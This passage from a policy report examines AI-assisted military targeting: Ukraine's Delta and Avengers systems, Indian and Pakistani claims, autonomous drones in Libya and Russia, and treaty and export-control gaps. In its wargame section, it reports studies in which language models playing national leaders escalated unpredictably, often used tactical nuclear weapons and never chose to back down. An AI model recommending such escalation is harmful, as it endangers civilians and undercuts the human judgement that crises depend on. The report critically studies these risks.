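The failure at Minab would be much easier to repeat. Any force can have outdated entries in its database, and one with fewer analysts and satellites will probably have more. If Palantir takes the same position with foreign customers, the buyer will be responsible for the quality of its own data, even if its staff expect the software to catch errors. No public source confirms that NATO's or Poland's version of Maven includes the new checks. A buyer could find out by entering a few sites it knows have changed use, such as a barracks that is now a clinic, and seeing whether the software flags them.

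Both campaigns partly support the rival claim that leading militaries have as much trouble auditing and overriding these systems as their customers do. Israel built its own tools, and the United States had the supplier's staff in Central Command's headquarters, but that access did not prevent the reported failures in either campaign. An importer would face the same haste and permissive orders, with less access to the people who could explain the software afterwards. If it received a target from an ally, its officers might see only the final classification and be unable to learn that an analyst in another country had questioned it years before.

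## What is known from Ukraine, South Asia and other later adopters

Ukraine has used targeting software in a full-scale war for more than four years, and it built its best-known systems itself. No other middle power offers as much evidence of how such software works in combat. But Ukraine can consult its own programmers, which puts it in a different position from states that buy a finished product. There is much less evidence from India, Pakistan and the buyers of Turkish drones.

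### Delta, Avengers, Kropyva and GIS Arta

Delta is a digital map that Ukrainian units share. A volunteer group called Aerorozvidka created it in the years after 2014. At the time, drone crews passed sightings to the artillery through a chain of radio calls, and the target had often gone before the guns fired. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026) reports that the army mostly kept using paper maps until Russia's 2022 invasion, and that Delta had become its common battlefield system by the summer of 2025.

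Avengers is the AI that searches the video in Vezha, Delta's video module. James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter pilot who spent six months with the American assistance group for Ukraine, describes the steps in an article for the Modern War Institute. An operator has thirty live drone feeds on a screen, and Avengers flags a probable vehicle in one of them. A person looks at it, labels it only as precisely as the evidence allows (perhaps just "car" or "unknown") and publishes it on the map. The entry includes the image, coordinates, time, source, and the name or handle of whoever reported it. If the local commander already has the authority to attack, a nearby crew can attack immediately.

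This is a better record than many forces keep. A crew that doubts whether a truck is a launcher can open the image and message the people who filmed it, which gives the crew information beyond the software's summary. Méheut and Konovalova also saw the software put orange frames around objects when it couldn't easily tell friend from foe, which at least alerts the operator to look more closely. Andreasen doesn't mention whether the entry also records the model's version and score, which an audit would need.

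Kropyva and GIS Arta mainly serve the artillery. With Kropyva, an observer enters a target's coordinates on a tablet, and the app sends them to the nearest battery and does the ballistic calculations. United24 Media reports nearly 200,000 installations of the app. GIS Arta chooses which guns should fire. Batteries mark themselves as available, and an algorithm weighs the type of target, its position and the range before assigning the job, according to New America's *How Ukraine’s “Uber for Artillery” is Leading the Software War Against Russia*.

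It's uncertain whether either of these two systems uses machine learning, and Nadibaidze and colleagues note that some experts call them traditional software. Much of Ukraine's speed may therefore come from connecting people who couldn't previously talk to each other, a benefit that a buyer of AI detection software would not automatically get. Nadibaidze and colleagues also describe Griselda, which does use AI, to sort intelligence from satellites, social media and hacked databases.

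### Who reports the speed and accuracy figures

The published times come from officials, one battalion and outside analysts. The military analyst Tom Cooper gives figures for Kropyva in *….and now something entirely different…*. The other figures come from the accounts above or the Ukrainian government.

| System | Reported time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Avengers | 2.2 seconds to detect an item | Ukraine's defence ministry |
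| Griselda | 28 seconds from information entering the system to someone receiving it | Mykhailo Fedorov, then digital minister |
| GIS Arta | As little as 30 to 45 seconds from acquiring a target to a fire mission | New America |
| Kropyva | One minute to engage an unplanned target, a third of the earlier time | Cooper |
| Delta | Three to five minutes from reporting a position to the first rounds, down from at least 20 | A battalion chief of staff, quoted by Méheut and Konovalova |

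The times cover different parts of the targeting cycle, so nobody can add them up or use them to rank the systems. None of them shows how long a person spent deciding whether the target was real.

The accuracy figure usually given for Avengers is 70 per cent. Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025) calls it "accuracy", but the ministry's wording describes a detection rate, the share of enemy targets in the video that the software finds. The software therefore misses three in ten. The ministry has not published how often the software mistakes other objects for targets, such as a tractor for a tank. Digital State, a Ukrainian government site, says that Avengers can detect camouflaged vehicles in fog, snow or low light, but gives no separate rates for such cases. According to ThePrint, the ministry declined to give Reuters information about Avengers.

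The 70 per cent figure has also stayed the same while the range of targets it covers has widened. Earlier accounts applied it to vehicles and equipment. By August 2026, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* applied it to "all enemy targets", in a passage that follows a list including infantry and drones. A soldier under a tree is much harder to spot than a tank on a road, so either the software has improved a great deal or someone has reused the old figure for a wider claim.

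A 70 per cent detection rate can be good enough when several drones watch the same ground. If three drones' chances of missing a vehicle were independent, all three would miss it less than 3 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). They often won't be independent, because netting that hides a vehicle from one drone will probably hide it from the others.

Avengers may also search only a small part of the available video. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says Avengers processes more than 100,000 drone streams a month. In a separate release, *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*, the ministry says Delta carries more than 75,000 streams a day, or about 2.25 million a month. If the ministry counts streams the same way in both, the AI searches fewer than one in twenty, and either people watch the rest or nobody does.

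Reviewers seem to have had a manageable number of detections to check, at least in 2024. The ministry reported 12,000 a week at the time, or one every 50 seconds for the whole country, shared among many crews. False alarms would add to that, by about 3,300 a day if each stream that Avengers now processes produced one.

### Combat as a test

The Japan Times (2022) reported that Delta had barely been tried in battle when Ukraine's military headquarters deployed it in summer 2022. Much of the testing has since happened during the war, as engineers retrain models on new combat footage and units drop tools that don't help them. Andreasen argues that four years of such testing amount to a record no American programme can match, and he wants the US Army to license Delta now.

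Combat is a useful test because the camouflage and jamming are real and users complain quickly. The data also stays close to current conditions, which is the main defence against distribution shift. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, based on dozens of interviews, describes developers who train small models on small datasets so that they can update them fast. It reports that drones with autonomous navigation reach their targets 70 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for manual flight, but that the expected result is a hit within a "reasonable radius". That is accurate enough for hitting a truck in a field, but much less acceptable if the truck is beside a house.

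Pilots have used this experience to decide when not to use the automation. Some drones can lock on to a target and fly the last stretch by themselves. Andreasen found that experienced Ukrainian pilots frequently prefer to fly that stretch by hand, because they hit more often and notice when the lock has jumped to the wrong object. This is probably sound judgement rather than algorithm aversion, since they have seen both methods many times. New operators lack that experience, and CSIS reports that training for the autonomous functions can take as little as 30 minutes.

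The lock is most useful when jamming has cut the drone's link to its pilot, who then can't call the drone off. CSIS describes operators as able to override autonomous functions, but they have to make that decision before the link fails.

Strike records are a poor measure of a detector's errors. In a hypothetical month, 1,000 enemy vehicles pass in front of the cameras. The software flags 700 of them, along with 100 civilian cars. Reviewers dismiss 80 of the cars, and crews then hit 500 enemy vehicles and the remaining 20 cars. The log contains 520 hits, each with a video of the strike, but omits the 300 enemy vehicles that the software missed. The 20 cars count as successes unless somebody watching the video notices what they were. If engineers train the next model on the log, they teach it that those cars were targets.

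Ukraine's reward system may make this problem worse. Under the Army of Drones Bonus programme, units earn points for hits that Delta confirms. Confirmed hits rose from 105,798 in January 2026 to 200,218 in June. The video requirement probably discourages units from inventing hits, but they have little reason to report that they struck the wrong vehicle. The ministry also mentions an independent assessment of Delta, but it covered cybersecurity, not accuracy.

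Lyuba Shipovich, who runs the Ukrainian technology group Dignitas Ukraine, told CEPA that tools like Delta have "dramatically reduced friendly fire". The claim is plausible, because a crew that can see its own side's positions is less likely to attack them. But she gave no figures, and her organisation promotes such technology.

Ukraine thus has things an importer may lack, including the developers, the footage and the right to change the model. This is consistent with the claim that importing a system widens the audit and override gap, but doesn't prove it, because Ukraine's system has no published error rate and there is no comparable importer. The United Kingdom is considering using Ukrainian data for target identification, according to *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026), but a partner like this would still have to count errors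 itself.

### Drones that chose their own targets

Systems that search for, choose and attack a target by themselves are still uncommon in Ukraine, according to Andreasen. The defence ministry says that among the most common uses of its data is a drone that enters an assigned area, detects a target on its own and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". That phrase could mean attacking the target or sending back a picture.

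Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a New Scientist report in which a Ukrainian manufacturer described a test near Bakhmut about two years ago. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. The manufacturer has a commercial interest in the claim. If it is true, the drones' ability to tell soldiers from civilians hardly mattered, because their instructions did not require it.

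Russia has also used such drones. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), summarising The New York Times, reports that one exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. According to The Insider, which also summarises the Times, operators directed the drone to the petrol station, and its AI, reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks, chose the target only at the end. The drone failed to get round a building and blew up nearby. Headlines that called it fully autonomous therefore slightly overstated its autonomy. The account of the strike comes from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage.

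The case is evidence about the war and Russian conduct, not about how a middle power's system performs. Local air defence officials say Russia has been aiming such drones at civilian objects, including pumps and tanks at petrol stations, according to The San Juan Daily Star. The strike was therefore not a misidentification in the usual sense, and a more accurate model would still have hit the propane tank. Such deaths are still a small part of the total. Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* reports that the United Nations recorded 437 civilian deaths in Ukraine that month, 111 of them from short-range drones.

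### Operation Sindoor

India launched Operation Sindoor on 7 May 2025, attacking nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir after gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam the month before. Four days of air combat, drone attacks and missile strikes followed. Gupta writes, without giving figures, that the conflict demonstrated India's AI-assisted targeting, while the country still depended on foreign hardware.

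In October 2025 the Indian press quoted Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran the Indian army's information systems during the operation, as saying that AI had helped to identify and rank threats with 94 per cent accuracy. He described an Indian-made application that collates electronic intelligence, such as signals from radars and radios, and a system called Trinetra that gave commanders a shared picture of the battlefield.

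It isn't clear whether the 94 per cent is the share of radars that the software identified correctly, the share of threats it ranked as an expert would have, or something else. The army has published no sample size, test method or rate of false alarms, and no outside body is known to have checked the claim. Satellite images can confirm that a missile hit an air base, but not that software found it. Many of India's targets were air bases and buildings whose positions had been known for years, so good results against them would be weak evidence of how well the software handles mobile launchers.

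Less is public about Pakistan. Its air force opened a Centre of Artificial Intelligence and Computing in 2020. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Pakistan had linked its Chinese-made fighters with radars and a Swedish-made surveillance aircraft to give pilots a shared view of the battle, and Pakistani officials said this helped them shoot down Indian jets. Such a data link doesn't need machine learning. India said that Pakistan sent 300 to 400 drones across the border in one night and that the wreckage suggested a Turkish model, but neither government has shown that AI chose the drones' targets.

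Both governments reported civilian deaths, and neither has connected any of them to targeting software. The best-documented misidentification in fighting between the two countries involved no reported AI. On 27 February 2019, during an air battle with Pakistan, an Indian air defence missile shot down an Indian helicopter near Budgam, killing the six airmen aboard and a civilian on the ground. The head of the air force later called it a big mistake. The case is a useful baseline for judging targeting software. Software that reliably recognised friendly aircraft might have prevented the error, but a wrong identification would have made the missile crew surer that the helicopter was hostile.

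### Libya, and the search for other failures

The best-known case involving an exported system is also among the least certain. In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya reported that in 2020 forces allied to the government in Tripoli had used drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" to pursue retreating troops and supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. The panel said these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator.

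The panel described what the Kargu-2 could do, but didn't establish that one had been in its autonomous mode during a particular attack, or that one had killed anybody. Many news reports nonetheless called this the first killing by an autonomous weapon. The manufacturer's chief executive said in 2021 that the drone can't select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button. He had an obvious interest in saying so, although the company had also advertised the drone's autonomous abilities. Without the drone's logs or a witness from the crew, there is no good way to determine whether a Kargu-2 attacked autonomously.

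Documented civilian deaths from drones are easier to find than documented errors by AI. In January 2022 an Ethiopian strike on a camp for displaced people at Dedebit, in Tigray, killed at least 57 civilians, according to Human Rights Watch, and fragments matched a Turkish munition carried by the Bayraktar TB2 drone. In December 2023 a Nigerian army drone killed at least 85 people at a religious gathering in the village of Tudun Biri. The army said its personnel had mistaken the crowd's behaviour for that of bandits. There is no public evidence that software identified the target in either case. However, the personnel at Tudun Biri were judging people by how they gathered and moved, and a military that buys an AI targeting system might one day leave that judgement to a model trained on data from another country's war.

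The table has separate grades for the evidence that each event happened and the evidence that AI identified or chose the target. "Strong" means physical evidence, an official admission or many independent accounts, and "weak" means the word of one interested party.

| Case | The event | AI's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, Avengers in daily use | Strong | Strong for detection; error rates rest on official claims |
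| Ukraine, drone test near Bakhmut | Weak | Weak; the manufacturer's account |
| Russia, Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Strong | Moderate; Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage |
| India, Operation Sindoor, May 2025 | Strong | Weak; the army's claim, without a method |
| Pakistan, May 2025 | Strong for the drones and air combat | Weak |
| India, helicopter at Budgam, 2019 | Strong; the air force admitted it | None reported |
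| Libya, Kargu-2, 2020 | Moderate for the weapon's use | Contested |
| Ethiopia, Dedebit, 2022 | Strong | None reported |
| Nigeria, Tudun Biri, 2023 | Strong; the army admitted it | None reported |

The table contains no confirmed case of a middle power's AI causing a death by wrongly identifying a target. This does not show that these systems are safe, because such a case becomes public only if somebody outside the force reaches the site or the survivors and somebody inside then reveals that software was involved. If investigators examined one wrongful strike in ten, and the software's role emerged in a fifth of those, each error would have a 2 per cent chance of becoming known as an AI error. There would still be an 82 per cent chance (0.98¹⁰) that the public had heard of none after ten such errors, and a 13 per cent chance after 100.

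The American strike on the school at Minab became known as a Maven case because satellite companies had photographed the site for years and officials in Washington talked to reporters. Neither source would be available for a strike on a village in a closed border area. The lack of similar reports from middle powers may also be because most of them have so far used AI to choose few targets. Both explanations are probably partly true, but the available evidence doesn't show how much each contributes.

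### Faster targeting on both sides of a border

A force that finds targets faster can also answer an attack faster. If its enemy can do the same, each side has less time to find out whether the first shot was deliberate.

As a rough illustration using Ukraine's figures, if two armies each need 20 minutes to locate the source of an attack and fire back, one exchange (a shot from each side) takes 40 minutes. If each needs only four minutes, an exchange takes eight. On 10 May 2025, a senior Pakistani officer telephoned his Indian counterpart at 3:35 p.m. Indian time, and they agreed that firing would stop at 5 p.m. In those 85 minutes, the slower armies could have completed two exchanges and the faster ones ten.

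The illustration assumes that each side fires as soon as it can, which governments usually prevent. An artillery battery that can fire in four minutes still needs permission to fire across an international border, and in May 2025 political leaders on both sides chose the main strikes. Speed is more dangerous where leaders have given that permission in advance. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) recommends that NATO give advance permission for situations with little time, to avoid both escalation and paralysis. This would certainly reduce paralysis, but its effect on escalation depends on how well instructions written beforehand fit a crisis that nobody foresaw.

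Kunertova also warns that the failure of a complex system can be hard to tell from enemy interference. If an Indian air defence network loses its picture of the border for ten minutes, officers may suspect a Pakistani cyberattack when the cause was a bad update. Gupta raises the possibility that two states in a border conflict might depend on the same cloud or model provider. If the provider restricted a service, or a fault affected only one of the two states, the company could appear to be taking sides.

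### Wargames and language-model simulations

One wargame gives some support to these worries. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, describes a game about a future crisis in East Asia in which the United States, China, Japan and others had autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. This was a single exploratory game, so it can show how such escalation might happen but not how often it would.

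At the Atlantic Council workshop behind Kunertova's report, experts ranked possible responses to an imagined attack by swarms of AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by conventional strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They regarded a nuclear explosion to disable the drones' electronics as politically unacceptable. They cared much more about the target, the damage and the casualties than about whether the attacker had used AI. The experts had time to deliberate, and people who have four minutes and incomplete reports may choose differently.

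In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of simulated countries. In each simulation, eight nations run by the same model chose from 27 actions over 14 turns. They tested five models in three scenarios. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some occasionally used nuclear weapons. The models date from 2023 or earlier, however, and today's are far more capable.

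Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) found that newer models weren't noticeably more cautious. Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of them, though full strategic nuclear war was rare. No model ever chose to give way, even when losing. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive in games with a deadline. The deadline effect is the result most directly relevant to faster targeting, since it suggests that time pressure can change what the same model recommends.

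Twenty out of 21 games is a high proportion, but the sample is small. Even if the games were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 76 to almost 100 per cent, and they weren't fully independent because the same three models played all of them. The scenarios, which Payne wrote to test nuclear strategy, were also severe, and the models had no indication that real people would die.

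Max Lamparth and colleagues' *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared 214 national security experts with language models in the same imagined crisis between the United States and China. Their choices were broadly similar, but the models could be more aggressive, and the models' answers shifted considerably when the researchers changed the scenario. An officer who asks such a model for options might therefore get advice that depends on how he phrased the question.

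All three studies concern models that advise or replace political leaders, whereas Avengers and Kropyva find vehicles and pass on coordinates. The results would be more relevant to assistants such as SPECTR, a chatbot linked to Delta that Ukrainian commanders will soon be able to try when planning attacks, according to Méheut and Konovalova. Even then, planning an assault on a trench is very different from deciding whether to use a nuclear weapon.

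### Whether better information calms a crisis

Many people instead expect AI to make escalation less likely. Leaders often escalate because they fear a threat that doesn't exist, and better information can remove that fear. In 1961, American satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than Washington had believed, which weakened the case for a hurried build-up. Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Code, Command, and Conflict*, expect AI to reduce mistaken identifications and describe systems that could pause an attack when they detect civilians. They also warn of unintended escalation that leaves less time for diplomacy.

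Unmanned systems may also help limit escalation. Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022) found that players responded less forcefully when an enemy shot down a drone than a crewed aircraft. Two countries that use drones to watch their border could lose several without facing demands to retaliate.

However, commanders need to know why forces have moved, not only that they have. A detector can show that forty tanks have moved to the border, but not whether they are there to invade or to train. A commander who learns of the tanks within seconds, without an explanation, may be more frightened than one who learns of them the next day with one.

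Sharing the information matters too. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a cruise missile, which carried no warhead and landed near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu, killing nobody. Pakistan had tracked it on radar and didn't retaliate, so accurate information, or at least patience, helped both countries. India took two days to admit the accident publicly. A hotline call in the first minutes would have helped Pakistan's officers more than a faster way of classifying the missile.

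Even accurate information can make a crisis worse when nuclear weapons are involved. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better sensors and more accurate weapons make it easier to find and destroy an enemy's nuclear forces. Pakistan and India both rely partly on missiles that move by road. If Pakistani commanders believed that Indian software could find their launchers, they might disperse them early or feel pressure to use them before losing them. They could feel that pressure even if the software missed three launchers in ten, because they could not check its error rate either.

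## International rules and export controls

No treaty in force requires a supplier to tell a foreign buyer how often its targeting software is wrong. Governments discuss military AI at summits, in the UN General Assembly and in treaty talks in Geneva. National export rules determine who may buy it. The longest-running talks concern autonomous weapons, but most of the targeting software that middle powers have bought or built makes recommendations to a person.

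| Instrument | Whom it binds | Does it cover decision support? | What a buyer gains for audit or override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit documents, 2023 to 2026 | Nobody legally; 35 states endorsed the latest | Yes | Shared aims |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Nobody legally; more than 50 states endorsed it | Yes | A promise that each state will make its own systems auditable |
| General Assembly resolutions, 2025 | Nobody | One of the two does | Nothing directly |
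| Geneva experts' text, 2026 | Nobody so far | Perhaps, if the software feeds an autonomous weapon | A principle of human control, without traceability |
| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | More than 110 states, but not the United States, Turkey or Israel | It doesn't mention software | Nothing directly |
| US export licences | American exporters and, through licence terms, their customers | Often | Nothing directly; the monitoring serves the supplier's government |

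The EU's AI Act will require a company that sells a Polish bank software for scoring loan applicants to build in automatic logs and a way for staff to reject the output. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so these requirements don't apply to software the Polish army buys to rank targets.

### Summits and the Political Declaration

In 2023, the Netherlands started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 60 countries endorsed that year's "Call to Action", and about 60 endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in 2024. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, only 35 endorsed "Pathways to Action" at A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, and the United States and China did not.

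The two great powers can account directly for at most two of the roughly 25 lost endorsements. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who wrote the Council's analysis and ran the aircraft identification experiments, think many governments hesitate to sign principles while they are unsure of their relations with Washington. This is plausible, but they cite no government that gave this reason.

The Seoul document comes closest to meeting an auditor's needs. The states that endorsed it agreed that relevant personnel should be able to understand, explain and trace the outputs of military AI, but not that suppliers must hand over the records needed to do so.

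The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the 2023 summit and revised it that November. States that endorse it say they will test military AI rigorously throughout its life and keep the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. They also say that the methods, data and documentation behind a system should be open to audit by "their relevant defense personnel". Because "their" refers to the endorsing state's own personnel, the United States can keep this promise by letting American officers audit Maven, even if officers in an importing country such as Poland can't.

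Under the declaration's training clause, anyone who uses or approves the use of military AI should understand its capabilities and limits well enough to make judgements suited to the context and reduce the risk of automation bias. The clause sets no minimum hours and no test of whether the training worked, so even the 30-minute courses for some of Ukraine's autonomous drone functions might satisfy it.

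Even so, the clause could be useful in a negotiation. A buyer could ask an American company for error rates, arguing that its operators need them for the training Washington recommended. The request would be more persuasive if the American government still promoted the declaration. Kahn and Horowitz, who was a Pentagon official when the United States launched the declaration, suggest that the summits take over some of the help with training and policy its members used to give one another.

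### The General Assembly

The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on military uses of AI in December 2025. The resolution on lethal autonomous weapons passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, and the one on military AI more broadly passed by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed both. Poland, a buyer of Maven, and Turkey, an exporter of armed drones, abstained on the first but co-sponsored the second. This carried little risk for either country, because the resolution they co-sponsored committed states only to further discussion.

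Governments seem to have thought less about decision support than about autonomous weapons. When UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for views on military AI other than autonomous weapons, 31 states replied, compared with 73 that had answered a similar request about autonomous weapons a year earlier. The 31 states raised many of the relevant subjects, including traceability, explainability and AI that directly supports combat operations.

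Guterres recommended a dedicated process on military AI. The Assembly instead scheduled three days of informal exchanges in Geneva for June 2026, open to governments, companies and researchers. Under the resolution, participants were to share their perspectives but had no mandate to negotiate, so a state could take part fully without changing how it buys or tests military AI.

### What the Geneva experts agreed

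The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, such as blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts has led its work on lethal autonomous weapons since 2017. From 2024 to 2026 the group's task was to agree by consensus on the elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

Much of the argument concerned the definition of autonomous weapons. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal", while most states thought it could create a loophole for weapons that injure people or destroy property. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, to exclude ordinary guided missiles. Britain and others replied that selecting a target already involves identifying it. Bruun and colleagues think these technical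 points reflect a disagreement over scope, because a narrow definition leaves more of a state's own weapons outside the rules.

States also disagreed about human control. Most accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which allows for closer supervision near a town than on the open sea. Austria and Pakistan said that existing law already implies such control, while the United States called it useful guidance. India and Israel questioned whether it would apply during design as well as use. This matters to buyers because the supplier decides during design whether an operator can stop the system.

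The group adopted its text in early September 2026. It defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text*, had required the combination to be "functionally integrated".

The change could bring some targeting software under the rules. The international lawyer Aurel Sari gives the example of a military weather station that supplies data to a missile battery (*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The battery can fire without the station, so the old wording would have excluded the station. Under the new wording, a sensor or an analysis program might count as part of a weapon merely because it can supply data to one, and might then need an Article 36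 review. The group's chair said the two versions mean the same thing, and Sari doubts whether states intended the broader reading.

Suppose a detection model finds a truck under netting. If it sends the detection to an officer who approves the strike, a human has intervened, and the system probably falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. If it sends the coordinates to a drone that attacks by itself, the model is arguably part of such a weapon. An officer who approves every target after 20 seconds would probably still count as intervening, so a state could avoid the rules by using an officer who never rejects a target.

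The final text is also weaker on audit than earlier drafts. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that negotiators removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, along with references to design and development. Auditors rely on all of these, and an importer can't observe the design stage. A buyer can still ask for such information, but can't cite an agreed international text if the supplier refuses. Human Rights Watch blames Russia, the United States and other states for weakening widely supported provisions.

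Some of the surviving provisions may also have little force. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations. The ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, was more favourable, telling the experts in August that their draft was already "a strong and sufficient basis" for treaty negotiations (ICRC working paper, 2026).

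### The November Review Conference

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' text. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on binding rules, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them could block the proposal.

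Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua lists Ukraine among the states that supported or would accept a new protocol. This is some evidence that a country can use AI heavily in a war and still be open to limits, although accepting a protocol is a weaker commitment than proposing one.

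On 21 November the members agreed that government experts would "elaborate" an instrument within two years. The experts may recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument remained possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that the month before, in a General Assembly committee, 163 states had backed negotiations.

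The figures of 163 and about 100 don't necessarily conflict, because the General Assembly has 193 members and voting for a non-binding resolution is easier than demanding a binding treaty. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of opening negotiations, 70 of them members of the convention. Support seems to have grown in the autumn, though the counts may measure slightly different positions.

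Even a successful negotiation would take years to affect a buyer. A protocol to the convention enters into force six months after 20 states have accepted it. The protocol on explosive remnants of war, adopted in November 2003, took three years to take effect. At that pace, a protocol on autonomous weapons adopted at the end of 2028 would take effect in late 2031, when Poland's five-year contract for Maven is due to end.

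### What export controls cover

Most arms-exporting states require a licence for military software as well as for weapons. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that includes Turkey, India and South Korea, keeps common lists of arms and of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Each member makes its own licensing decisions. Changes to the lists need consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block them, as it can in the Geneva talks. China and Israel are not members, though Israel bases its controls largely on the lists.

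The Arms Trade Treaty obliges exporters to assess whether arms would be used to commit serious violations of the laws of war. It covers tanks, combat aircraft, missiles and some components, and many lawyers read it as covering armed drones, but it doesn't name software. An exporter could satisfy the treaty by studying the buyer's conduct without measuring how the product performs on the buyer's terrain.

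US export rules depend on what the software was made for. Exporting targeting and fire-control systems designed for military use, and software directly related to them, generally requires State Department approval. Commercial software that a force adapts for targeting may fall under the Commerce Department's looser dual-use rules, and often needs no licence for export to an ally. Two programs that do the same job, such as marking trucks on a map, can therefore face different controls.

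Export controls can also make an audit harder. American arms rules treat sharing much of the technical information about a controlled product with foreigners as an export in itself. An American company that wants to give Polish engineers its source code or detailed design records may need US government permission, even if it has already sold Poland the product. The restriction has a good reason, since the same records could help an enemy defeat the system. But a buyer may have to negotiate with the US government as well as the vendor for the information it needs.

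Export rules for model weights are less settled. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, but exempting open models. The rule would also have limited sales of advanced chips to most countries, including Poland, India and Israel. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Washington can still act without such a threshold, as it did in June 2026 when it barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models.

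A threshold of that size, meant for the largest language models, wouldn't cover an ordinary targeting detector. As a rough illustration, suppose developers train a small model to detect launchers, using 10,000 images, 300 passes through the set, and 3 × 10¹¹ operations per image on each pass. Training would take 9 × 10¹⁷ operations, and the threshold is about 100 million times higher.

Cloud access is hard to fit into export rules written for shipments. The Commerce Department has generally treated renting out computing power as a service, not as an export of the chip. A foreign force could therefore use a chip in an American data centre even if exporting the same chip to it would require a licence. Members of Congress wrote the Remote Access Security Act to close this gap. The arms rules are stricter, because helping a foreign force use a controlled military product can itself require approval.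 Software lawfully published for anyone to download is mostly outside both sets of rules.

### Where end-use monitoring stops

After a sale, American officials may check that the customer still has the product, stores it securely and hasn't passed it to anyone else. The Pentagon runs the Golden Sentry programme for government-to-government sales, and the State Department runs Blue Lantern for commercial ones. An inspector can check a missile's serial number against a list, but software is easy to copy, so finding the licensed server in the right room does little to show where else the program is running.

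These programmes are also poor at detecting misuse. The US Government Accountability Office reported in *Northern Triangle* (2022) that Guatemalan authorities had used armoured jeeps supplied by the Pentagon to intimidate American embassy staff, and that the Pentagon lacked policies for recording and investigating such allegations. Misuse of targeting software would be much less visible. To discover that staff approved each target in seconds, an inspector would have to read the review logs, which a force at war is unlikely to show to a foreign official.

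Monitoring usually doesn't cover the software's output either. A buyer could give a neighbour a list of targets without sharing the program, or use the program's labels to train its own model. Licence terms can forbid both, but there is no reliable way to tell from a list of coordinates which software produced it.

End-use monitoring lets the seller's government check the buyer, but gives the buyer no way to check the product. The government could use export licences to help the buyer do this, by approving a sale only if the vendor supplied error rates, the test conditions and notice of each new version. The exporting country would benefit too, because its own forces may one day receive a target from the customer's system.

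### The push to export

The United States also encourages the sales that it controls through licences. In April 2025 the president ordered officials to speed up foreign arms sales. In July an executive order set up a programme to promote exports of the whole "American AI technology stack", from chips and data systems to models and applications. Neither order was specific to targeting software, but a state that buys the full package could depend on American companies for every layer of a targeting system built on it.

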